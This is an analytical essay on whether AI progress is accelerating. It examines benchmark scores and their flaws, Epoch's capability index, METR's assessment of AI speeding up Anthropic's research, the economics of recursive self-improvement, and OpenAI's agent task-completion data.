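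The ARC-AGI benchmarks, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, test reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles rather than knowledge. In the first two versions, each puzzle gives a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. When the foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, the best public models scored below 10%. In February 2026 Google announced a score of 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, which the foundation had verified.

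ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests models on small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the benchmark was released. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

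GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The 62.7% score came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, so it is the figure to compare with earlier scores. The 99.9% score came from a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view during a long session. The gap between 0.5% and 99.9% therefore reflects different software as well as different models. The higher score still matters to users, who can choose whatever software works best.

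All three rises are far too large to be noise. Models now solve most problems of these kinds, while earlier models failed nearly all of them. But success on one kind of problem may be a poor predictor of success on another. In its yearly AI Index, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI notes that models good enough to win a gold medal in a mathematics olympiad are still unreliable at telling the time (Stanford HAI, 2026).

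### Faulty questions, leaked answers and practice

SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix a bug in real software, then runs automatic tests on the fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct fix, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so any later slowdown in scores might have come from the benchmark rather than the models.

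OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original repair can pass even a faulty test by reproducing the solution the test was written to accept. A score well above 84% could therefore be a sign of memorization. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

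Even a sound benchmark can overstate a model's ability if its answers leak. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30% of a benchmark's problems and can solve half of the rest. It scores 65%. If the next version has memorised 60% and can still solve only half of the rest, it scores 80% without being any better at solving problems. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk.

Faulty questions are common in other benchmarks too. Stanford HAI cites a review of widely used benchmarks in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% for MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath also addressed errors in 42% of its problems. These errors hardly affect the conclusion that models improved greatly on Tier 4. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the best score of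 5% would equal about 9% of the rest. The correction did make a score near 100% possible.

Companies' efforts to do well on popular benchmarks may also make progress look more general than it is. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, two fields in which companies have explicitly tried to improve their models. Both fields suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. In his essay on AI charts, Naam similarly argues that benchmarks in general favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones because they are scored mechanically.

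A model that trains on many mathematics problems may become better at mathematics rather than just memorise answers, but this does not show that it has improved equally at everything else. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that newer models do worse than older ones on Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which tests judgement about AI safety research, once a shortcut to the answers is removed. Some score below chance. He suggests that the models may disagree with the benchmark's creators about how to do research. If so, the benchmark measures agreement with its creators more than ability.

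### The reply that new tests fall too

Defenders of the argument can reply that models also improve on new tests, such as FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems did not exist for earlier models to memorise. Scores on new benchmarks start near zero and climb, whereas they would stay low if models had only learned the answers to old ones. This is good evidence that models are becoming more able, at least at the kinds of task in benchmarks.

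The speed at which AI systems come to do well on new benchmarks is weaker evidence that progress is accelerating. They took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, which dates from 2019, less than one year to do well on ARC-AGI-2, and six months to pass 60% on ARC-AGI-3. These times are getting shorter, but designers choose a new benchmark's difficulty with existing models in mind. How long a benchmark lasts depends on how far its questions are beyond those models and how much the questions vary in difficulty.

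Mowshowitz thinks that the questions in most benchmarks vary less in difficulty than their designers believe. When ability rises at a constant rate, scores follow an S-curve, which is steeper when the questions are closer in difficulty. Designers could avoid a steep curve by including questions over a very wide range of difficulty, but Mowshowitz says they almost never do, partly because people have underestimated how fast AI would progress.

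### How the index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. It uses item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI compares the result to chess ratings, which use players' results against other opponents to rank players who have never played each other.

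Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, which is its ECI, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula for a model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. For example, ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%.

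WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08. The last row of the table is based on an assumed rise in ability of 14 ECI points a year.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
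| Time needed at 14 points a year | 2.5 years | 11 months |

AI appears to be improving much faster on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML, even though the same models were tested on both.

Epoch AI knows only the scores and must estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from them simultaneously. For example, suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easier one, and a middle model scores 73%. By the formula, the middle model is 10 points above the old one. The middle model scores 27% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 10 points above the model's capability. A new model scores 50% on the harder benchmark, which puts it 20 points above the old model, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

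The real calculation also allows for noise in the scores and gives each capability a range of plausible values. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between those two models. The calculation does not use release dates, so it does not assume that newer models are better or that progress follows any particular trend.

The formula can also show whether Tier 4 scores rose faster than steady progress would predict. The highest ECI rose from 147.5 in July 2025 to about 167 in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra appeared. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, that 19.5-point rise would take a score from 5% to about 76%. Reaching 97.6% would require a slope of 0.34. If Tier 4 is somewhat steeper than ARC-AGI, its scores could therefore have risen as they did without any acceleration in the index.

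ARC-AGI-3 would need an even steeper slope. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% with an ECI of 155, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with an ECI of 167, which implies a slope of about 0.48. Scores on these games may rise abruptly once a model learns to explore, or models may have improved faster at this kind of task than overall, possibly because companies worked on it.

Because the index is a single number, it cannot describe uneven abilities. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on specialist science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The index also depends on benchmarks that are still hard enough, because a score near 100% doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test's difficulty. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjustment to a common range, so the index cannot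 rate the newest models if too few benchmarks are hard enough for them.

### How fast the index has risen

Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both analyses suggest that progress sped up in 2024, but their estimates of the size and timing differ.

The contrast is larger between types of model. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. However, in Epoch's list of record scores, the best non-reasoning score rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, from March 2023 to February 2024, and then by 11 points in the following year. Much of the difference between 6 and 14 therefore comes from the slow year after GPT-4, which had been far ahead of other models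 when it appeared. The 90% figure is less affected by this, because it compares about two years of frontier progress on each side of the break and so includes GPT-4's original leap.

GPT-4 led the index for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has since changed hands 17 times and that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. This faster turnover mostly shows that the leading companies are close together, not that progress has sped up dramatically. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises by about two points in seven weeks, which is less than the uncertainty in most scores. For example, Claude Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 with 162.5 points against 161.7, but its 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

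Comparing the models that held the record score provides a check on the pace since September 2024. These rates use only the first and last model in each period, so they differ slightly from Epoch AI's fitted trend. GPT-6 Astra's score comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the model, and the others come from Epoch AI's list of record scores.

| Period | First model | Last model | Points a year |
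|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 | o1-mini, 136.6 | GPT-5, 150 | 14.8 |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5, 150 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 14.9 |
| August 2025 to September 2026 | GPT-5, 150 | GPT-6 Astra, 167 | 15.8 |

OpenAI calculates its own version of the index. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article about OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gives its slope as 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The article contrasts this with Epoch AI's figure of 14, which covers a longer period. Over roughly the same months as OpenAI's figure, Epoch AI's scores rise by 15 to 16 points a year, so the two versions nearly agree. OpenAI also says that its models score higher on its version than on Epoch AI's, but this would raise the slope only if the advantage grew from one model to the next.

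### One speed-up or two

The table fits a single speed-up in 2024 followed by a steady pace. The rate of progress from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 is almost the same as in the eleven months before GPT-5. Anthropic's Mythos Preview doesn't settle whether progress sped up again early in 2026. It was well ahead of trend on Anthropic's AECI, but Todd cites an outside estimate that it was roughly on trend on Epoch AI's scale. One of his readers pointed out that this estimate was only a conversion of Anthropic's own scores, so it is not independent evidence.

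Later scores offer more support for a second speed-up. Globaia, which plots Epoch AI's data, puts the frontier at 174. If that figure dates from mid-November 2026, the frontier had risen by about 19 points a year since GPT-5. It would have reached 168 at 14 points a year, or 171 at OpenAI's rate of 16.4. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, matches Anthropic's latest Fable model on the ECI.

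Part of this rise may come from recalculating the index. Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores when it adds data, and Globaia puts GPT-4 at 122, compared with 126 in Epoch AI's earlier list. The index fixes the scores of GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If new data reduced the estimated difference in ability between those two models by a fifth, each point would represent less ability, and GPT-6 Astra's score would rise from 167 to about 171 with no change in the model. Scores from different editions of the index therefore can't show a change of pace unless someone recalculates the old ones too.

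OpenAI has also published evidence about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes comparing models by their perplexity, which measures how well they predict text they have not seen. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's models hardly improved on this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. They then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model is better still.

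Mowshowitz takes this as further evidence that progress is accelerating. From 2023 to late 2025, most of OpenAI's gains came from reasoning and other training after pretraining, and now pretraining is improving too. But better pretraining is an input to capability and shouldn't be counted as a gain in capability itself. The ECI rose by 27 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while perplexity barely changed, so there is no reason to expect the two to move together now. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. The improvement in pretraining began with GPT-5.3, whose coding version came out in February 2026, and the public index kept rising at its earlier pace for at least four months after that.

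## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The latest index scores hint at a second speed-up in 2026 but do not settle the matter. If AI systems are helping to build their successors, there is a reason to expect one, and to expect it to last. That argument has four steps:

1. AI does a growing share of the work of AI research.
2. This makes the research faster.
3. Faster research produces better models sooner.
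4. Better models speed up research by more than its rising difficulty slows it down.

Any of these steps can fail. A company could hand nearly all its programming to AI while its researchers still spend the week waiting for experiments to finish. It could run twice as many experiments and learn little from the extra ones. Or it could get better models sooner but find each further improvement so much harder that the pace drops back to where it was.

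The most detailed evidence comes from a single company. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

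### How much of the work AI does

In "When AI builds itself" (June 2026), Anthropic divides its history into stages. Until 2023, its staff wrote code and documents on their laptops. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots into their editors. From 2025, coding agents edited whole files, and they can now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic gives no date for the final stage, in which models build and train their successors.

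The essay also states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged (added to its shared software) in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Claude's share of the code is weak evidence of how much of the research it does. A researcher who has Claude write all the code can still do most of the thinking by deciding what to test and interpreting the results.

Anthropic tried a more direct measure in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that the share of its AI research work that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so Claude was in effect helping to assess its own contribution.

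Anthropic also tests how well its models could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on this test, the later Mythos 5 scored lower, at 50.3%, and an unreleased model known as Model 2 scored 62.8%. A score of 62.8% doesn't mean that Model 2 could replace that share of the staff.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though the researchers saw "signs of life". So AI does a large and growing part of the work, but people still direct most of it.

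### From more code to faster research

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used several standard economic models to estimate how much this increase sped up research. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before, he concluded that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. This is his personal estimate, and others at METR disagree with it. He adds that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

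One common model shows how such an estimate works. If a researcher used to spend a share s of her time on coding, then

research output = (code output)^s × (other output)^(1−s)

where each output is 1 at the start. If she now produces eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, her research output is 8^s. For someone who spent half her time coding, this is 2.8. For someone who spent a quarter of it coding, it is only 1.7, so the result depends heavily on what the job was like before.

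Readers of Kwa's post questioned whether coding was the bottleneck in research. Suppose every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as choosing a question or interpreting a result, and that this takes half of a researcher's time. Even if coding then took no time, she could only double her output of useful code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that code doesn't always need that much other work or that much of the new code adds little. One reader favoured the second explanation, because faster coding lets a team try more ideas without increasing the share that are good.

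Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. According to The Indian Express, METR drew on interviews and informal Slack polls in which users of the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

METR calls these answers hard to interpret. It had already criticised Anthropic for relying on such a survey in its February risk report. METR's May review of that report objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" (METR, 2026). Outside Anthropic, people report smaller gains. METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, whose median answer was that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor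 of 1.4 to 2, though METR gives reasons to doubt even these gains.

The employees could be right about their own work even if the company as a whole is only twice as fast. Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the research process but not the other 45%, such as waiting for a model to train. If AI makes that 55% six times as fast, a project that used to take 100 days takes 45 + 55/6, or about 54 days. If AI makes it 12 times as fast a few months later, the project takes about 50 days. The speedup that employees notice would have doubled, but the project would be only about 8% shorter.

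The estimates vary partly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff polls | Own productivity with the best internal model, compared with no AI | about 12 |
| Anthropic's code count | Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 |
| Kwa | A researcher's output, from coding agents alone | more than 2 |
| METR's survey | Value of technical workers' output | 1.4–2 |

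Another outside estimate, from *My picture of the present in AI*, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at around 1.6 times, up from around 1.4 times at the start of 2026. The piece was written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos.

Anthropic's official estimates have also been lower than its employees'. In its August 2026 risk report, covered in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company judged that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was a factor just below two. According to Brinsa, the company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private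 version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but "not yet twice as fast" sounds more reassuring than "about twice as fast". METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

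### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Faster research matters here only if it produces better models. METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the public index. By its estimate, their scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out uncertainty about METR's method. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, to 2.9 when METR varied its analysis. Drawing also on the evidence Anthropic withheld, METR judges overall that the company is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

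METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more computing power each year, which accounts for some of each year's progress. But steady growth in computing power should bring steady progress, so it can't explain why the pace changed.

It is much harder to say how much of the change is due to AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). The same 80% implies a factor of about 1.2 if the pace has risen to 1.3 times the old rate, and 2.1 if it has tripled. These figures leave out any help that AI already gave researchers in 2024 and 2025.

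METR expected a smaller effect. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text, a marked acceleration would be surprising because research brings diminishing returns and depends on computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast. Team members still disagreed after seeing the internal evidence, and only most of them support the conclusion.

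### Other explanations for the faster pace

Anthropic had trailed its rivals on the public index and may partly have been catching up. METR lists reasons to think Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow, which would make its later growth look faster by comparison. If Anthropic's normal rate was a quarter higher than its record suggests, the factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.5.

METR also repeated the calculation with every developer's models, and the factor dropped to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If Anthropic was catching up, that could explain why it accelerated more than the industry did, but not why the industry's factor was 1.4.

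A second objection is that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then continued at its earlier rate. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put the earlier trend at about 13.6 AECI points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. A year of ordinary progress plus one such jump comes to 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the usual gain. If the jump came mid-year, a straight line fitted through the whole year could make that look like 1.6 times. One jump of this size is therefore too small to explain a factor of 1.9, which would need nearly 26 points.

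The unreleased models account for the difference. Anthropic trained three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's own estimate was at least 1.5 in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later one for a Haiku model. Adding the newest internal models, he reports, brought it to 1.9, the same as METR's. Successive models have therefore raised the estimate, whereas after a single jump it would have drifted back towards 1.

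More staff and more money for experiments could also have quickened the pace. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, since a company can test more ideas without making its largest training runs grow any faster. The timing supports this explanation for the start of the acceleration, which METR dates to late 2025, when AI agents were much weaker than they are now. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part then, but thinks AI's contribution has grown since. That is plausible, because AI now does much more of the work. The original causes may still be contributing, however, and the 80% figure is a guess about how the balance has shifted.

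The AECI may not measure the right kind of progress either. Like the public index, it is weighted towards work that is easy to check, and Anthropic's models are close to the top scores on more and more of its benchmarks. METR is unsure how far the faster pace extends to broader, vaguer work. It also says progress could be faster than the AECI indicates, since some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

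### What outsiders cannot check

METR submitted a report of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods), details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. METR writes that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

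In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

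His defence is reasonable if the redacted pages explain how to speed up research. But a reader who can't see them can't tell whether they do, or how much of METR's confidence comes from them.

METR was not entirely independent of Anthropic. It takes no payment for such work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data and, halfway through, dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

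It's unclear which way these pressures would bias the result. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when the report appeared, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up. But its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down, and its August report had given a lower figure than METR thought right. METR's criticism of that report is some evidence that METR did not just say what the company wanted to hear.

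Outsiders will be able to check part of the result later if Anthropic releases the internal models, or others as capable, because Epoch AI can then score them on benchmarks it chooses. If the result is right, Anthropic's models should rise on the public index at about twice their old rate. The frontier as a whole may not speed up as much, since other companies may have been progressing more slowly.

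### When progress would keep accelerating

The pace of AI progress can double once and then stay at the new level permanently. Progress will keep accelerating only if each new generation of models speeds up research again.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that writers use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Some mean any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which could describe almost every technology in history, since people have long used tools to make better tools. The paper defines a narrower idea, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps its own progress accelerating even if human labour, computing power and all other outside inputs stop growing. It derives the condition for this from elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

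A simplified calculation shows why such a condition exists. Suppose that each doubling of AI's capability, on some fixed scale, multiplies the amount of research done per month by m. Suppose also that improvements become harder to find, so that each doubling takes d times as much research as the one before. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d/m

Progress accelerates by itself if m is greater than d. The doubling time stays constant if the two are equal and grows if m is smaller. When outside inputs such as staff and computing power also multiply research by x during each doubling, the ratio becomes d/(m·x). In the table below, the first doubling takes six months.

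| m (help from AI) | d (rising difficulty) | x (growth in outside inputs) | Time for the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 | none | 3.4 months |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | none | 12.4 months |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 months |

AI is equally helpful in all three cases. In the second, each generation of models makes research 50% more productive, but progress still slows. In the third, progress accelerates, but only because the company keeps hiring people and buying chips. An outsider who saw only the rising scores could not tell the third case from the first.

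Anthropic is still adding outside inputs, so a doubled pace does not show that its progress has become self-sustaining. To find out whether it has, researchers would need to know how much more research each generation of models makes possible and how much harder the next improvement becomes. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic removed from METR's report are directly relevant to that question.

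METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, data or computing power, whether for training or for experiments, would stop further progress within twelve months. It also saw no strongly diminishing returns, and concluded that there is a significant risk of still faster acceleration. However, METR changed its view of several bottlenecks more than once as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view.

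*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats whether the loop closes as a separate question from whether AI can do all of the research, although people often assume that the loop requires full automation. In the calculation above, a company could automate everything and still slow down if difficulty rose fast enough, or accelerate while people did much of the work if AI's help grew faster than the difficulty. METR made a related criticism in May, that Anthropic's case for low risk had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

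### How forecasters reacted

Mowshowitz says METR's report led many people to move their forecasts earlier, though he changed his own only slightly. He thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that a twofold speed-up has arrived several months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Other parts of that scenario were behind schedule in 2025, so he may be right about the speed-up even if the scenario is wrong overall. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

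The forecaster Peter Wildeford concluded that a trend based on released models may miss an acceleration that is already under way, because AI companies have better models than the public does and use far more computing power to run them. This supports Shumer's claim that most people judge AI by outdated versions, though in this case even paying subscribers don't have the latest models.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central estimate is well above that, but METR would not be surprised by a factor as low as 1.3. Greenblatt's forecast therefore looks too low, but it isn't clearly wrong.

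Others reacted mainly to the redactions. Brinsa complained that the public received the conclusion without the evidence, and Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation but wanted Congress to demand the full report. Some commentators accused the company of contradicting itself by warning about faster AI while helping to create it. Patrick Wood, the editor who introduces the German translation, was persuaded and shortened the doubling time of his personal "AI capability multiplier" from 3.1 months to 3.0, saying that METR had good reason to mention acceleration 153 times.

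Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's figures on automated research that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to doing all of it by the end of that year. This projection depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If the share of the work that Claude leads rose from 1% to 26% in six months and keeps rising in a straight line, it will reach about half in February 2027 and nearly all a year later. An S-curve through the same two points reaches 92% in February 2027. Anthropic's figures for this winter should show which curve is closer, provided the company publishes them and keeps rating the work the same way.

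## Performance in real work and effects on the economy

The best argument against the popular claim is that test scores have risen much faster than the measurable results of AI at work. Someone can accept nearly all the benchmark results and still argue that passing a test is not the same as doing a job. Some of the evidence now comes from AI companies, which have the newest models and strong reasons to use them.

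### OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. From March to October, their success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success varied widely by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's summary with figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad and may include some of the other categories.

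| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing the software that serves models to users | 25% |

Whether these figures show fast or slow progress depends on how reliable an agent has to be. METR's formula makes this visible. Treat the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric means of their limits) and draw the logistic curve through the two success rates for each month:

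| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of task that agents at OpenAI can complete with a 50% success rate is growing almost as fast as METR's chart would suggest, but the length they can complete with an 80% success rate has barely changed. The two differ because the curve relating success rate to task length became shallower, with β falling from about 1.0 to 0.66, as agents improved more on long tasks than the formula implies they did on short ones. The 80% figures are extrapolations, since they lie far below two hours, and both doubling times are based on only two months of data.

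A higher success rate can also help a great deal or not at all, depending on the starting rate. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes one. If the agent fails, she does the task herself. At a success rate of 23%, delegating takes her an average of 1 + 0.77 × 3, or 3.3 hours, which is longer than doing the task herself. At 46%, it takes 2.6 hours, saving her 13% of her time. She breaks even at 33%, so improvements below that level don't save her any time.

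OpenAI's researchers seem to value their agents. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep their agents for three months. In a separate question, the median answer was 30% of the team's computing power. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. But the researchers don't pay for their AI use, and they still credited people with most of the central ideas behind OpenAI's recent models.

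### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's data for January to July 2026 contradict the popular charts of AI progress. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Naam put the 80% horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, at roughly 15 minutes. He saw no improvement in July over the average for the whole period.

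In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam repeated the exercise in November with OpenAI's newer data and similar figures that Google had released with its Gemini Argon model. He estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He also uses the models' ECI scores to predict the horizons METR would measure, with a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. The predictions are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times his estimates. He thinks the gap is growing, but only OpenAI's data can support this, because Google published figures for a single period.

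Nobody has measured the nine-hour figure. The longest 80% horizon METR has published is 3.1 hours, for Mythos Preview, which is about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The true ratio is probably higher, because OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October, but Naam's estimate of 33 times depends on a rule fitted to older models.

The two sets of human times may also describe different people. METR times skilled professionals who are new to the project, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would need. If those estimates are for one of OpenAI's researchers, a task that METR would count as three hours might count as 18 minutes. A tenfold difference would reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to 3.3, which is about seven months of progress if horizons double every four months. Tenfold is the top of the range, so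 some gap would probably remain.

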